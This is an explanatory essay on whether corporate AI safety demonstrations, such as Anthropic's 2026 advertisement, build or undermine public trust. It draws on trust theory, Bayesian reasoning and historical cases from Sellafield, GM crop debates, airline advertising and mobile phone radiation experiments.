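# When corporate demonstrations of AI safety backfire and deepen public suspicion

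## Trust, warranted trust and the kinds of safety demonstration

Companies that build risky technology often try to reassure the public by showing that they take the danger seriously. They run public tests, invite outsiders to attack their systems, publish warnings and announce precautions, but sometimes this makes people more suspicious. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, ran a television advertisement in which a voice asks "Can AI be trusted?" *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) describes the advertisement's images of a burning house, a crowd under facial recognition and rows of tombstones. Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) presented the wider campaign as a way to hear and answer people's worries about AI, while Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, said he had thought the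 advertisement was satire.

To say whether the advertisement made things worse, one has to know what it could have made worse, and compared with what.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the willingness to rely on a company or system without being able to check it oneself. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures that someone who has a guarantee or a proof does not need to trust. Hardly anyone outside an AI company can inspect its models, so most people have little to go on besides trust or distrust.

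*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) offers a more formal definition, in which a person trusts an AI model if she believes that it can keep to some "contract", an explicit or implicit commitment about how it will behave, and accepts being vulnerable if it does not. Trust therefore requires some perceived risk, and it is always trust to do something in particular. Someone might trust an AI company to keep messages private but not to hold back a profitable product.

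Jacovi and colleagues also distinguish distrust from a lack of trust. Distrust includes a belief that the other party may act against one's interests, whereas someone who lacks trust may have no belief either way. So a safety demonstration can create distrust even among people who had no trust to lose.

A company or system is trustworthy if it would in fact do what people rely on it to do. Trust is the attitude of the person relying on it, so either can exist without the other. In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill listed honesty, reliability, competence and motivation as the qualities people should look for when judging trustworthiness. These are hard to observe, and O'Neill thinks the difficulty is fundamental. Untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, because a false promise fails at once if everyone can detect it.

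Pollsters mostly ask whom people trust, which is an easier question than whom they ought to trust. O'Neill objects that the answer to the first question doesn't settle the second, because many people can be wrong. An Anthropic survey found that 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, but this figure doesn't show whether too few or too many people trust them.

The formal definition concerns a model and its user, but it also applies fairly well to companies. Singh and Mayer, of North Carolina State University, argue that nobody can judge an AI system's trustworthiness separately from the organisation that uses it. Trust in organisations has an added complication, because people may trust an organisation's competence while doubting its integrity, or the reverse, as Tang, Wei and Ren (2026) explain in *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment*, a review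 of the psychology of risk. A flawless technical demonstration is evidence of competence, so it may do very little to reassure someone who is worried about the company's motives.

### When trust is warranted

Trust is warranted if it is caused by the trusted party's trustworthiness and would fall if that party were not trustworthy. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a user interface. Suppose a developer builds an accurate model and an attractive interface. A user who trusts the model because of the interface would still trust it if the developer swapped in a worse model, so that trust is unwarranted, even if the original model always works well. A user who trusts the model because of its accuracy would notice the swap.

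Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment to gauge how much of people's trust in a model is warranted. Researchers measure trust, make the model better or worse, then measure trust again. The more trust rises and falls with the model's real quality, the more of it was warranted.

Nobody can run that experiment on a whole company, but one can imagine it. If Anthropic had disbanded its safety teams a month before filming, the burning house and the tombstones would have looked the same, so any trust that viewers drew from the pictures alone was unwarranted. Anthropic's accompanying promise, to report publicly on what it does about people's questions and where it falls short, is a better candidate for warranting trust, because a company that had done nothing would find it awkward to keep, although it could still write a flattering report.

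A demonstration can raise or lower trust in a company, whether or not the company deserves it. Norris's *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022) describes four combinations, based on whether citizens trust a public institution and whether it is trustworthy. The Political Quarterly has published names for these combinations, which are adapted below to a company's demonstration.

| | The company is trustworthy | The company is not trustworthy |
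|---|---|---|
| Trust rises | Towards "skeptical trust": the company gains, and people rely on something that deserves it | Towards "compliant trust": the company gains, and people run a danger they do not see |
| Trust falls | Towards "cynical mistrust": the company loses, and people give up something that would have served them | Towards "skeptical mistrust": the company loses, and people are better protected |

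A company's press office will count both cells in the bottom row as failures, but only the left one is a failure for the public. O'Neill says that trust is valuable to those who give it only if they place it well, while misplaced trust is valuable to people who dupe others. In one of O'Neill's examples, supposedly canny professionals entrusted billions to Bernard Madoff. Anything that shook their confidence a few years before the fraud collapsed in 2008 would have ruined Madoff but rescued his clients. O'Neill illustrates the opposite error with parents who wrongly distrusted the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and so exposed their own and other people's children to measles.

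The table simplifies, since both trust and trustworthiness come in degrees. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, therefore treats the aim as calibration, or matching trust to what the system can do. If people trust even a fairly good company too much, a fall to about the right level is an improvement. Trust can also fall to the right level for a bad reason. If a picture of a graveyard makes a viewer distrust a careless company, she is safer, but only by luck, because the same picture would have made her distrust a careful company too.

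### Three kinds of demonstration

A safety demonstration is any public act by which a company tries to show that its technology is safe or that it handles danger responsibly. Much of the disagreement about whether demonstrations work comes from people having different kinds in mind.

In a staged test, the company chooses the conditions and the public only watches. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a set of harmful requests with answers from an early version, which complied, and from the launch version, which declined. Readers could see the improvement on those requests but had no say in which ones OpenAI published.

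In an open test, a company lets outsiders try to make its system fail. Anthropic ran such a test in February 2025, when it put a version of Claude behind new filters and invited anyone to try to get it to answer questions about chemical weapons. Open tests vary in how open they are, because the company still decides what outsiders may attack, for how long, and sometimes what they may publish afterwards.

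A safety announcement warns of a danger or describes a precaution, such as a pause, a policy or a delayed release. The advertisement is one example. Another is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards for more capable models and, as Gioino notes, is modelled on biosafety tiers. An announcement may describe real work inside the company, but the audience sees only the description.

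### What counts as a backfire

A demonstration backfires if it leaves distrust or perceived risk higher than it would have been without the demonstration. Perceived risk is how dangerous people judge something to be, and it depends on more than the probability of harm. Tang and colleagues list dread, familiarity and control among its influences. They also point out that people may tolerate a hazard they consider serious if they trust those in charge of it, and may reject a moderate one if they do not.

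The definition compares public trust after a demonstration with what it would have been had the demonstration never happened, but people often compare it with trust the week before instead. Suppose 40% of the public trust a company, the company holds an open test, and a month later 35% do. If an unrelated scandal would have pushed the figure down to 30% anyway, the test helped. If instead trust rises from 40% to 42% during a good year for the industry, when it would otherwise have reached 46%, the demonstration backfired, though the rise would make that hard to notice. Altman's joke and the mixed reactions that TechRadar's *I thought it was satire* reported show what some viewers made of Anthropic's advertisement, but not whether the public would have trusted Anthropic more without it.

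The missing comparison usually comes from an experiment with a control group. In *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,169 people in Germany and Greece to read different texts about radiation from mobile phones. Science has established no health risk from this radiation below the legal limits. Some people read only basic information, while others also read advice on how to reduce their exposure. On a seven-point scale, the advice raised ratings of the radiation's danger to someone who takes no precautions from 3.90 to 4.26. Trust in radiation protection authorities was 4.44 without the advice and 4.42 with it.

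That result is a backfire on perceived risk, not on trust, and the two need to be explained separately. People can conclude that something is more dangerous than they had thought without thinking any worse of those who told them. The reverse can also happen. In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (Wiedemann and Schütz, 2005), 84 Austrians, recruited among students and employees at a university, read about mobile phone masts. Those who also read that local authorities wanted residents to have a say in siting the masts, as a precaution, reported less trust that the public's health was protected, with no significant change in how threatened they felt. Both experiments concern public authorities (a fictional agency in the later one), and people may well react differently to a company with something to sell.

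A demonstration can also have no effect, but this is hard to establish. Eggeling‐Böcker and colleagues found near-identical trust scores in groups of more than 700 people each, which is decent evidence that the advice had almost no effect on trust, at least in the short run. Wiedemann and Schütz found no significant change in felt threat, but they had only 84 people, and small experiments tend to find no significant effect even when there is one.

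A demonstration can fail technically without backfiring. In Anthropic's open test, some participants eventually got past every level of the filters, so the system failed. Whether the test backfired depends on how the audience reacted, and some people may have thought better of a company that let others find the flaws. A test can also work as planned and still leave viewers convinced that the company rigged it.

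### How much a demonstration should move anyone

There is also the question of how far people ought to change their minds, and for that probability theory has a short rule. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds a person gives the claim before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the ones she should give it afterwards. Take a viewer who puts the odds that a company handles danger responsibly at 1 to 3, a probability of 25%, and who then watches the company pass its own staged test. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a responsible company would pass such a test nine times in ten and a careless one six times in ten. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and

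1/3 × 1.5 = 1/2

Odds of 1 to 2 are a probability of about 33%. The viewer has learned something, though not much, because careless companies usually pass too. If they passed as often as responsible ones, the ratio would be 1 and the test would be worthless as evidence, however impressive it looked, as in the interface example. At the other extreme, Jacovi and colleagues want an evaluation that a system can pass only if it is capable of keeping its contract, which would make the bottom number zero and the ratio infinite. Real tests fall between these extremes.

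A ratio below 1 lowers the odds, so a backfire is not necessarily a mistake. If viewers believe that companies with something to hide are the most likely to advertise their conscience, such an advertisement should make them more suspicious. People respond to the ratio they assume, and the resulting change in trust is warranted only if that ratio is roughly correct.

One piece of evidence can also support two claims. A hiker who sees bear-proof bins learns that the park's staff are careful and that there are bears. She could reasonably trust the staff more and feel less safe.

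### Three views and four disputes

One view holds that openness and public demonstrations build trust. People distrust what they cannot see, so a company with something good to show should gain trust by showing it. On this view, a demonstration has a likelihood ratio well above 1 for the claim that the company is responsible.

Gioino argues instead that talk of safety makes people more afraid, and cites the airlines, which learned to keep the word "safe" out of their advertising. On this view, a safety demonstration works as a danger cue, a message meant to reassure people but which they take as evidence that there is something to fear.

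The remaining view is that safety announcements serve the company. Warnings and policies cost little to issue, so a careless company would issue them as readily as a careful one, and the ratio is close to 1. Critics call this safety-washing, which means presenting work or statements as safety when they change little about the danger. The remedy, if there is one, is a costly signal, an act that an insincere company would find too expensive to imitate. Someone who holds this view can see public suspicion as a sign that people understand the situation.

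The three views differ on four questions. The first is what a staged safety test can prove when the company picked the conditions. The second is whether outside testers make a safety claim credible, or whether testers who depend on the company for access and pay mostly lend it their reputation. The third is whether admitting faults earns trust by showing honesty or reduces it by drawing attention to the faults. The fourth is whether the company's words or its conduct cause the distrust. Gioino blames the words. In an August 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, blames the industry's failure so far to deliver the benefits it promised, and he thinks actually curing cancer would win back more trust than any marketing campaign.

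## The view that openness and public demonstrations build trust

People who think openness builds trust usually begin with the damage secrecy does. When a company works in secret, outsiders have to guess what it is doing, and rumours spread. If the company then declines to answer questions, people naturally infer that the answers are bad. In 1982 the Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran almost all the nuclear power stations in England, hoped to build another at Sizewell. John Baker, a member of the board, wrote to the other members about opinion surveys carried out nearby. He said that too many people thought the board was secretive or didn't tell the truth, that even opponents were asking for more information, and that "few people understand or believe what we say."

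Britain's nuclear industry tried to reassure people by letting them see its work. Visitors to Hinkley Point in the 1970s could walk on top of a working reactor, and the station's manager thought this did a lot of good. Peter Webster, who managed the Oldbury station, recalled that many visitors probably felt more comfortable simply because they had been inside and come out safely. In 1984 the Central Electricity Generating Board also crashed a train into a nuclear fuel flask so that people could see whether it held.

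This argument is better than it may sound, because the visitor doesn't need to learn any reactor physics. It may be enough that the company lets her in to ask questions. A company with a lot to hide has more to lose from strangers' questions and should be less keen to invite them, so the invitation alone is some evidence that the company has less to hide. The strength of that evidence depends on what the visitors can get access to.

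AI companies give similar reasons for publishing their test results. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House, which listed under trust a promise to report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. When OpenAI opened a web page of safety test results in May 2025, it said the page was part of an effort to communicate more proactively about safety and hoped it would also support transparency across the field. Anthropic's 2026 campaign, which promises to hear people's worries and report back, rests on the same idea. Readers of these reports see only the results a company chose to publish, but anyone can question a chatbot at home, whereas visitors to a reactor had no way to test it themselves.

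### British Nuclear Fuels opens its doors

British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), the state-owned company that reprocessed spent reactor fuel at Sellafield, on the north-west coast of England, tried openness for longer than most. In November 1983 radioactive waste leaked from the site into the sea, which brought bad publicity. The company's first campaign was rejected as too political, according to *Sellafield Visitors Centre*, a summary from the IPA, the British advertising industry's professional body. From 1986 BNFL instead ran advertisements inviting people to visit its exhibition centre.

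IPA's *British Nuclear Fuels*, a summary of the same period, adds that the company was not allowed to argue for nuclear energy in its advertisements and had to stay impartial on political issues. An invitation was one of the few things it could advertise, so the rules may partly explain why BNFL preferred openness to argument.

In June 1988 Prince Philip opened a larger, £5 million visitors' centre. A communications employee at Sellafield, writing in the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *A trip down memory lane*, describes it as part of a desire to bring nuclear power "out of the shadows of secrecy". Visitors could go inside a mock reactor or watch a Victorian stage ghost move around in front of a reactor model while a voice explained the components. After a refurbishment in 1995 they could also meet a mascot called the Mighty Atom. More than 2 million people visited. The centre also gave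 anti-nuclear groups a public place to protest, and they camped nearby. BNFL invited them to talks, but they declined.

The IPA reports that a 1992 campaign promoting Sellafield as the area's leading attraction doubled visitor numbers in the first quarter compared with the same period in 1991, and even that BNFL's greater honesty and openness brought investment and jobs to the area. The IPA also reports, without figures, that people saw the company more positively after the earlier advertising. Both accounts come from papers submitted for the IPA's advertising awards, in which entrants try to persuade the judges that their advertising worked. The first quarter is also presumably a quiet time for tourism in the Lake District, when fewer extra visitors would double the total.

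Visitor numbers do not measure trust. The Sellafield employee remembers the centre as a place for school trips and somewhere to go on a rainy day. Children on a school trip haven't decided anything about BNFL, and adults who already liked the company may have been more likely to come. Finding out whether visits changed minds would require comparing visitors with similar people who stayed at home.

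In 1999 it emerged that workers at a small plant at Sellafield had falsified quality records. The plant made fuel pellets from a mixture of plutonium and uranium oxides for a Japanese customer. As a second check, staff were supposed to measure the diameters of a sample of pellets from each batch by hand, but some copied figures from earlier batches. Government inspectors concluded that the fuel was still safe to use, but that the falsification could not have happened in a plant with a proper safety culture. The customer rejected the fuel, and BNFL's chief executive resigned in 2000.

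Most of what BNFL had opened to the public was an exhibition. Visitors during this time saw the same ghost and diagrams that they would have seen if the staff had measured every pellet, so any trust they gained from the exhibits was unwarranted.

In December 2004 a MORI poll for BNFL found that 28% of people had a favourable impression of the nuclear industry or nuclear energy and 26% an unfavourable one. Grove-White, Kearnes and colleagues (2006), in *The role of nuclear power in a low carbon economy*, also give the figures for July 2001, when 19% were favourable and 49% unfavourable, so opinion had improved a lot, and soon after a scandal. They note that few people were thinking about nuclear power in those years, and that concern about climate change may have helped its image. The poll question also combined opinions of the industry with opinions of the technology. The figures don't show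 how the visitors' centre affected opinion over its sixteen years, because nobody knows what they would have been if BNFL had never built it.

Grove-White and colleagues describe a 2002 government consultation in which members of the public still saw the industry as inherently secretive, which was the complaint the centre was supposed to answer.

### The deficit model

BNFL's advertising assumed that informing people would calm them, because worry was, in the IPA summary's words, "inversely related to knowledge". Social scientists call this the deficit model. It holds that people resist a technology out of ignorance, superstition and fear, and that their opinions would move closer to the experts' if they understood the science better. Baker had complained that people neither understood nor believed the electricity board, and the deficit model addresses only the lack of understanding.

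Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, tested the model on 193 national surveys from 40 countries over 15 years. In each survey, respondents took a short factual quiz, with questions such as whether the oxygen we breathe comes from plants, and gave their opinions about science in general or about particular technologies. Allum and colleagues then made 499 estimates of how opinion varied with knowledge, after allowing for age, sex and education.

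The average standardised coefficient was 0.08. A person whose quiz score is one standard deviation higher than another's will, on average, have an attitude 0.08 of a standard deviation more favourable. If attitudes were scored like IQ, with a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be a difference of about one point. The effect is tiny but consistent. In *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries.

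The size of the effect depends on the technology. Adding up the estimates in Allum and colleagues' model gives a coefficient of about 0.12 between general scientific knowledge and attitudes to nuclear power, close to the 0.14 for attitudes to science as a whole. For genetically modified (GM) food it is only about 0.03, which they treat as zero. The coefficient between knowledge of biology and genetics and attitudes to GM food is a little higher, at about 0.07. So the deficit model explains attitudes to BNFL's business somewhat better than attitudes to a seed company's, but it doesn't explain either very well.

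None of this shows that teaching people science changes their minds. Allum and colleagues deliberately avoid causal claims, and people who already like science may learn more of it. Allum and colleagues also cite an earlier British study in which people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology tended to be strongly for or against it, which suggests that knowledge can strengthen people's opinions without determining which side they take.

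The surveys measured textbook knowledge, but someone deciding whether to rely on BNFL needs to know about the company itself. In 2000, someone well informed about the company would have known about the pellets and would probably have trusted it less as a result.

### "GM Nation?"

In the summer of 2003 the British government tried openness on a national scale with GM crops. Retailers had taken GM tomato paste off their shelves, campaigners had attacked field trials, and Monsanto, which sold GM seed, had tried advertising to the British public in 1998. Before deciding whether to let farmers grow the crops commercially, the government paid for a six-week public debate called "GM Nation?", overseen by an independent board with members from all sides of the dispute.

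Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005), in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, describe how it worked. About 20,000 people came to open meetings, which ranged from six large national events to more than 600 small local ones, and the organisers received 36,553 completed questionnaires. To check whether the people who came were typical, the organisers also recruited 77 members of the public, chosen to reflect the population, and put them into ten groups. Each group met, spent two weeks exploring the subject with official materials and anything else its members could find, and then met again. The 77 filled in the questionnaire at both meetings.

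One of the main conclusions of a UK study of public views on GMOs was that people's attitudes hardened and their concerns intensified as they engaged with the subject (Times Higher Education, *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study*, 2003). This is roughly the opposite of what the deficit model predicts.

Rowe and colleagues, the debate's official evaluators, objected that the participants were not representative of the public and were more negative about GM food. To measure the difference, they commissioned a survey of 1,363 people, chosen to represent the whole population, just after the debate closed. In the survey, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither (Ipsos, *GM Food*). Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) compared these answers with the debate's questionnaires in *Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk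 Decision Making*, and concluded that the participants had selected themselves and that the wider public was much more ambivalent. McCarthy reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that the biotechnology industry's trade body said campaign groups had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms, and that the debate's chairman rejected the accusation.

The evaluators were right about the questionnaires, but their objection doesn't apply to the finding that attitudes hardened. According to the official summary, reproduced in GMWatch's *UK public strongly rejects GM foods*, that evidence came from the recruited groups, whose members had not turned up because they felt strongly about GM. The finding is weak for other reasons: it rests on only 77 people, and there was no comparable group that spent the fortnight thinking about something else. The recruits also became more willing to accept some possible benefits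 of GM, so they didn't simply turn against it.

In the rest of the country, by contrast, opposition to GM food fell from 56% in February 2003 to 46% in June and 36% after the debate. Support didn't rise to match, and the share with no view either way grew. The debate probably had little to do with this, because it hardly reached most people. A House of Commons committee complained in *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003) that the debate had failed to engage anyone beyond a self-selecting group who already held views, and blamed the government for providing too small a budget and far too little time.

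Other figures from the same survey are closer to a measure of trust. In 2002, 41% of people disagreed that the government adequately regulated GM food, and a year later 55% did, although the 2002 sample was only 296 people. Over the same period, the share who thought GM food was a bad thing fell from 44% to 40%. Confidence in the government as a regulator seems to have fallen, while opinions of the food barely changed.

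Participants in the "GM Nation?" debate suspected that it would have little influence, and Rowe and colleagues found that they were right, since the government set its policy with no clear input from the results. People who expect to be ignored have little reason to trust the organisers more for inviting them, so it would be unfair to conclude from this debate that listening to people doesn't build trust.

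### Sellafield's neighbours

If seeing a site builds trust in its operator, BNFL's neighbours should have trusted it most. They lived near the visitors' centre, and many local jobs depended on the site. About five years after the centre opened, *Public perceptions and the nuclear industry in West Cumbria* (Waterton, Wynne and Grove-White, 1993) reported their views to the county council, based on 12 focus groups.

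The researchers found a good deal of acceptance among local people but not much trust. Venables (2011) summarises their argument in *Risk, Trust and Place*, a thesis on communities near nuclear power stations. BNFL provided jobs and sponsored local activities in an isolated area with few alternatives, so people put up with the risks and buried their worries about them. The researchers called this a "dependency syndrome". Many people believed that the company withheld information about leaks and discharges. BNFL also gave an impression of certainty and total control, which seems to have made local people believe it less.

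Dependence can look like trust because the two lead to much the same behaviour. A man who doesn't trust BNFL's plant, but has no other employer within reach, may still work there, stay in the town, not protest and say he isn't worried, just as a man who trusts it would. He may even avoid thinking about the danger, because thinking about it would make it harder to stay.

One way to tell the two men apart is to offer them something they can refuse. The industry's proposal to build an underground store for radioactive waste in the area was unpopular, and local people could presumably oppose it without endangering the jobs they already had.

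Twelve focus groups can't show how many people felt this way, and hidden anxiety is hard to establish. Venables criticises a study of people living near the French reprocessing plant at La Hague because its author took almost everything they said or did as a sign of muted fear, which makes it hard to imagine what would have counted against the theory. The same criticism could apply to the claim of buried worries in Cumbria, although the distrust there was less hidden, since people had a specific complaint about withheld information.

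A survey taken soon afterwards found milder attitudes. In *Public opinion and nuclear power*, Francis Wainwright (1995) questioned a representative sample of people in Cockermouth, another Cumbrian town, in 1994. They were fairly friendly towards the industry, and more so towards BNFL than towards nuclear companies in general. But more of them welcomed environmental groups, which they saw as watchdogs, than supported BNFL's presence. This is consistent with people tolerating the company but wanting someone else to monitor it.

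### Where openness works and where it doesn't

The view best explains trust between people who deal with each other regularly. Support for nuclear power tends to be higher near existing power stations than in the country as a whole, and Pidgeon (2011) lists familiarity, trust in local managers and economic benefits among the reasons. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear seen as 'part of the landscape'* describes research in which people living near a plant had great trust in its operators, while some distrusted the wider nuclear industry, the government and national regulators. Dependence on the plant may account for part of this, but it doesn't obviously explain why people would trust the local managers and doubt the industry that employs them. Years of contact might explain it, because residents can ask a manager who lives nearby awkward questions and find that manager again if an answer turns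 out to be false.

A visitors' centre provides much less of this kind of contact, and a page of test results provides almost none. An AI company's users may know its product very well without ever meeting anyone who works there.

The view is also right that secrecy does harm. One reason BNFL's neighbours gave for distrusting it was that they believed it withheld information. But disclosure may not do as much good as secrecy does harm, particularly when the company chooses what to disclose. The view also doesn't explain why some people like a technology less after looking into it, as the recruits in "GM Nation?" apparently did, or why an attempt to reassure people should frighten them. A visitor who had never worried about Sellafield, for example, would have learned that there was a case against it from Prince Philip, who said when he opened the Sellafield centre that nobody could judge nuclear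 power reasonably without knowing the case for both sides.

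## The view that talk of safety makes people more afraid

Visitors chose to go to Sellafield, but an advertisement also reaches people who were not thinking about danger, and it may make them start. Airlines have worried about this for most of their history, and Gioino's case against Anthropic rests largely on the airlines' experience.

### What the airlines learned

*Commercial pacification*, by the historian Richard Popp, describes how American advertisers dealt with the fear of flying between the 1920s and the 1970s. Airlines kept adding seats, so they needed new passengers, many of whom were frightened. The theories that the fear was feminine and that it came from an underdeveloped psyche shaped the advertising. Both treat the fear as a flaw in the customer, although aeroplanes crashed much more often then than they do now.

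By the 1930s, according to Gioino's account of Popp's research, airlines followed unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in their advertisements, because any of these might make a reader think of a crash.

The rules seem to have applied to pictures more than words. Linshi (2015), in *Why Airlines Don't Talk About Safety In Their Ads*, reports that airlines in the 1920s and 1930s often mentioned safety because they had to persuade people to try an unproven way of travelling. So the early airlines avoided reminders of danger but apparently didn't think the word "safe" was one.

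*Transport Low Level*, an old news report in Time, describes a custom among airlines against calling a rival's route risky, because a customer who heard this might take a train instead. American Airlines had just told the public that flying with it was safer and more comfortable. United replied with a newspaper advertisement pointing out that the Rocky Mountains run all the way from Canada to Mexico, which probably didn't reassure passengers who were nervous about flying over mountains. Gioino similarly complains that Anthropic's claim to be the safe AI company implies that AI in general is unsafe.

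The Holmes Report's *Fear of Flying* (1989) reports two reasons airlines' public relations staff gave for not talking about safety. One is that reassurance makes passengers wonder why they need it. The other is that any airline can have a crash, and one that has boasted about safety then loses its credibility too. Bill Jackman, of the US airlines' trade association, said that if you talk about safety and then have an accident, you look worse than if you had "kept your mouth shut."

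Only the first reason is about frightening people, yet the industry's most famous example illustrates the second. In the 1980s, Pan Am responded to terrorist threats with advertisements insisting that it was safe and secure. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. The aviation security expert Glen Winn, whom Linshi quotes, thinks this episode persuaded airlines to stop bragging about safety. But Pan Am's advertisements would have looked terrible after the bombing even if they had calmed every passenger.

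The evidence for the first reason is mostly the opinion of people who work in marketing. They may well have learned something from experience, but they don't seem to have compared passengers who saw a safety advertisement with passengers who saw a different one. Joseph Baladi, writing in Campaign Asia, gives another explanation, which is that airlines stopped talking about safety because they believed better aircraft had led passengers to take it for granted. American passengers didn't take it for granted in early 1989, when 64% of people in a poll said that flying was less safe than it had been five years earlier. The Holmes Report nevertheless found no sign that flying was becoming less popular.

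Some airlines tried to show their care without advertising it. American Airlines promoted the skill of its pilots and mechanics. El Al, the Israeli airline, asked passengers to arrive two hours early for security checks. Gerry Schwartz, who handled its publicity in New York, thought most people accepted this because they knew it made them safer. His account suggests that even precautions as visible as El Al's don't always frighten people.

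Al Becker of American Airlines summed up the industry's approach to safety as "you do it; you don't talk about it." An airline can follow that approach more easily than an AI company can. Governments inspect aircraft and publish accident statistics, and Jackman's association used those statistics to argue the industry's case. If an AI company didn't talk about its safety work, the public would have much less evidence for judging how safe its systems are.

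### How people received Anthropic's advertisement

Anthropic's advertisement "There's hope in hard questions" did nearly everything that airlines avoid. It showed a burning house, tombstones, someone sleeping on a city street and what looked like people working in a mine. One of the voices asked who would hit the brakes if necessary.

On Monday 13 July 2026, Sam Altman posted that he had kept checking whether the advertisement came from a fake account with a name like "c1audeai". The next day, Landymore (2026) published *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. Сизов (2026), in *Найновіша реклама Anthropic лякає людей* ("Anthropic's newest advertisement frightens people"), collected other reactions from social media. One critic thought Anthropic was an amazing company with the worst corporate communications in history. Another thought its staff must be living in an AI bubble. A third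 was appalled that the question about the brakes accompanied a shot of what appeared to be Arlington National Cemetery.

These reactions are weak evidence that the advertisement frightened the public. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, and people who post about an advertisement are not typical of those who see it. Most of the comments are also about taste, and someone can find a shot of a military cemetery offensive without becoming more afraid of AI.

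Gioino thinks that engineers, safety researchers, business customers and investors take Anthropic's warnings as a sign of diligence, while the general public sees only a dystopian future. This is plausible, but the early reactions don't fit it very well. According to Сизов, many of the people who mocked the advertisement seemed to work in the technology industry, the audience that was supposed to like it.

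Gioino also cites polls. In a recent Gallup survey, nearly half of American adults under 30 said that AI does more harm than good, up sharply from the year before, and trust in businesses' use of AI fell after two years of gains. More than three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac that they trust AI only rarely or sometimes. The polls show that people are worried about AI, but not why. Young people, for example, might be worried about jobs regardless of what Anthropic said. Dario Amodei denies that executives' warnings are the cause.

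The advertisement is also a poor test of the airlines' fear that passengers would hear "we are safe" and think of a crash, because Anthropic showed the frightening images itself and asked outright whether people could trust AI. Anthropic could reply that people already had these worries, since TechRadar reports that the voices came from real people the company had spoken to. Whether that reply is right depends on how many viewers were already worried, which can't be determined from the reactions.

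### How a danger cue works

One way a message meant to reassure people can frighten them is by reminding them of the danger, even if it gives them no new information about it. Gioino cites the linguist George Lakoff's example that someone told not to think of an elephant can't obey without thinking of one.

The other way talk of safety can make people more afraid is by inference. A listener hears that an organisation has issued a warning or taken a precaution and wonders why. One obvious answer is that it knows of a danger, so she concludes that the danger is more likely than she had thought, even if the organisation also told her not to worry.

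It can be reasonable to become more afraid after hearing a company talk about safety, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that a new product is dangerous. She believes there is a 60% chance the company would issue a warning if the product were dangerous and a 20% chance if it were not, since careful companies sometimes warn about products that turn out to be harmless. Then the company issues a warning.

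Imagine 1,000 products like this one. Of these, 50 are dangerous, and the company warns about 30 of them. The other 950 are harmless, and it warns about 190 of those. That makes 220 warnings, of which 30 concern a real danger, so the listener should now put the probability at 30/220, or about 14%. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. It is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, her prior odds are 1 to 19, and

1/19 × 3 = 3/19

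Odds of 3 to 19 are a probability of 3/22, again about 14%. She has nearly tripled her estimate of the danger without making a mistake. Most such warnings are still false alarms, but she would be wrong to ignore this one.

How far she should move depends on when she thinks the company would issue a warning. If she believes it would warn about only one harmless product in twenty, the ratio is 12 and her estimate will rise to about 39%. If the company really warns about one in five, an estimate of 14% is reasonable and the rest of her fear comes from misunderstanding the company's habits. The company could correct this by making those habits better known, for instance by explaining that it issues the same warning with every product. In-flight safety briefings are an extreme case. The law requires one on every flight, so a passenger learns nothing from it about whether her own aeroplane is likely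 to crash, though it may still make her think about crashing.

By the same reasoning, silence should reassure people. The company stays silent about 780 of the 1,000 products, and only 20 of those are dangerous, so a listener who notices the silence should lower her estimate of the risk from 5% to about 2.6%. Averaged over warnings and silences, her estimate stays at 5%. But people notice warnings much more than silence. If they respond only to the warnings, they will end up too afraid, even if they respond to each warning correctly.

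Unlike a bare warning, a precaution also reduces the danger. In the example, it would have to remove about 63% of the danger to bring the listener's estimate from 14% back to the 5% she started with. If it removed only half, her estimate would be about 7%, and she would be more worried than before she heard of the precaution, even though it had made her safer. Researchers therefore need to ask people how dangerous something is with and without the precaution, as some of the better experiments do.

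### Experiments on mobile phone radiation

Most experiments on whether precautions frighten people concern the electromagnetic fields from mobile phones and their masts. These fields are a convenient subject because authorities often recommend precautions against them while also saying that there is no established harm below the legal limits.

Wiedemann and Schütz ran the first such experiment they knew of in October 2003, with 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck. Everyone read that people were debating the risks of "electrosmog" and that an international commission considered the current limits adequate. One group read nothing about precautions. The other three each read about one precaution as well: the commission's advice to keep exposure from phones as low as possible, local demands to keep masts away from places such as schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's decision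 to make its limits ten times stricter in areas where people spend a lot of time. Everyone then rated how threatened they felt on a scale from 1 to 7.

People who read about any of the three precautions felt more threatened, on average. The difference was statistically significant for the sensitive places and the stricter limits, but narrowly missed significance for the advice to keep exposure low (p = 0.074). The effect was small, with the text people read accounting for about 5% of the variation in how threatened they felt. Wiedemann and Schütz had asked everyone beforehand about other risks, such as smoking and nuclear power, and the groups did not differ on those.

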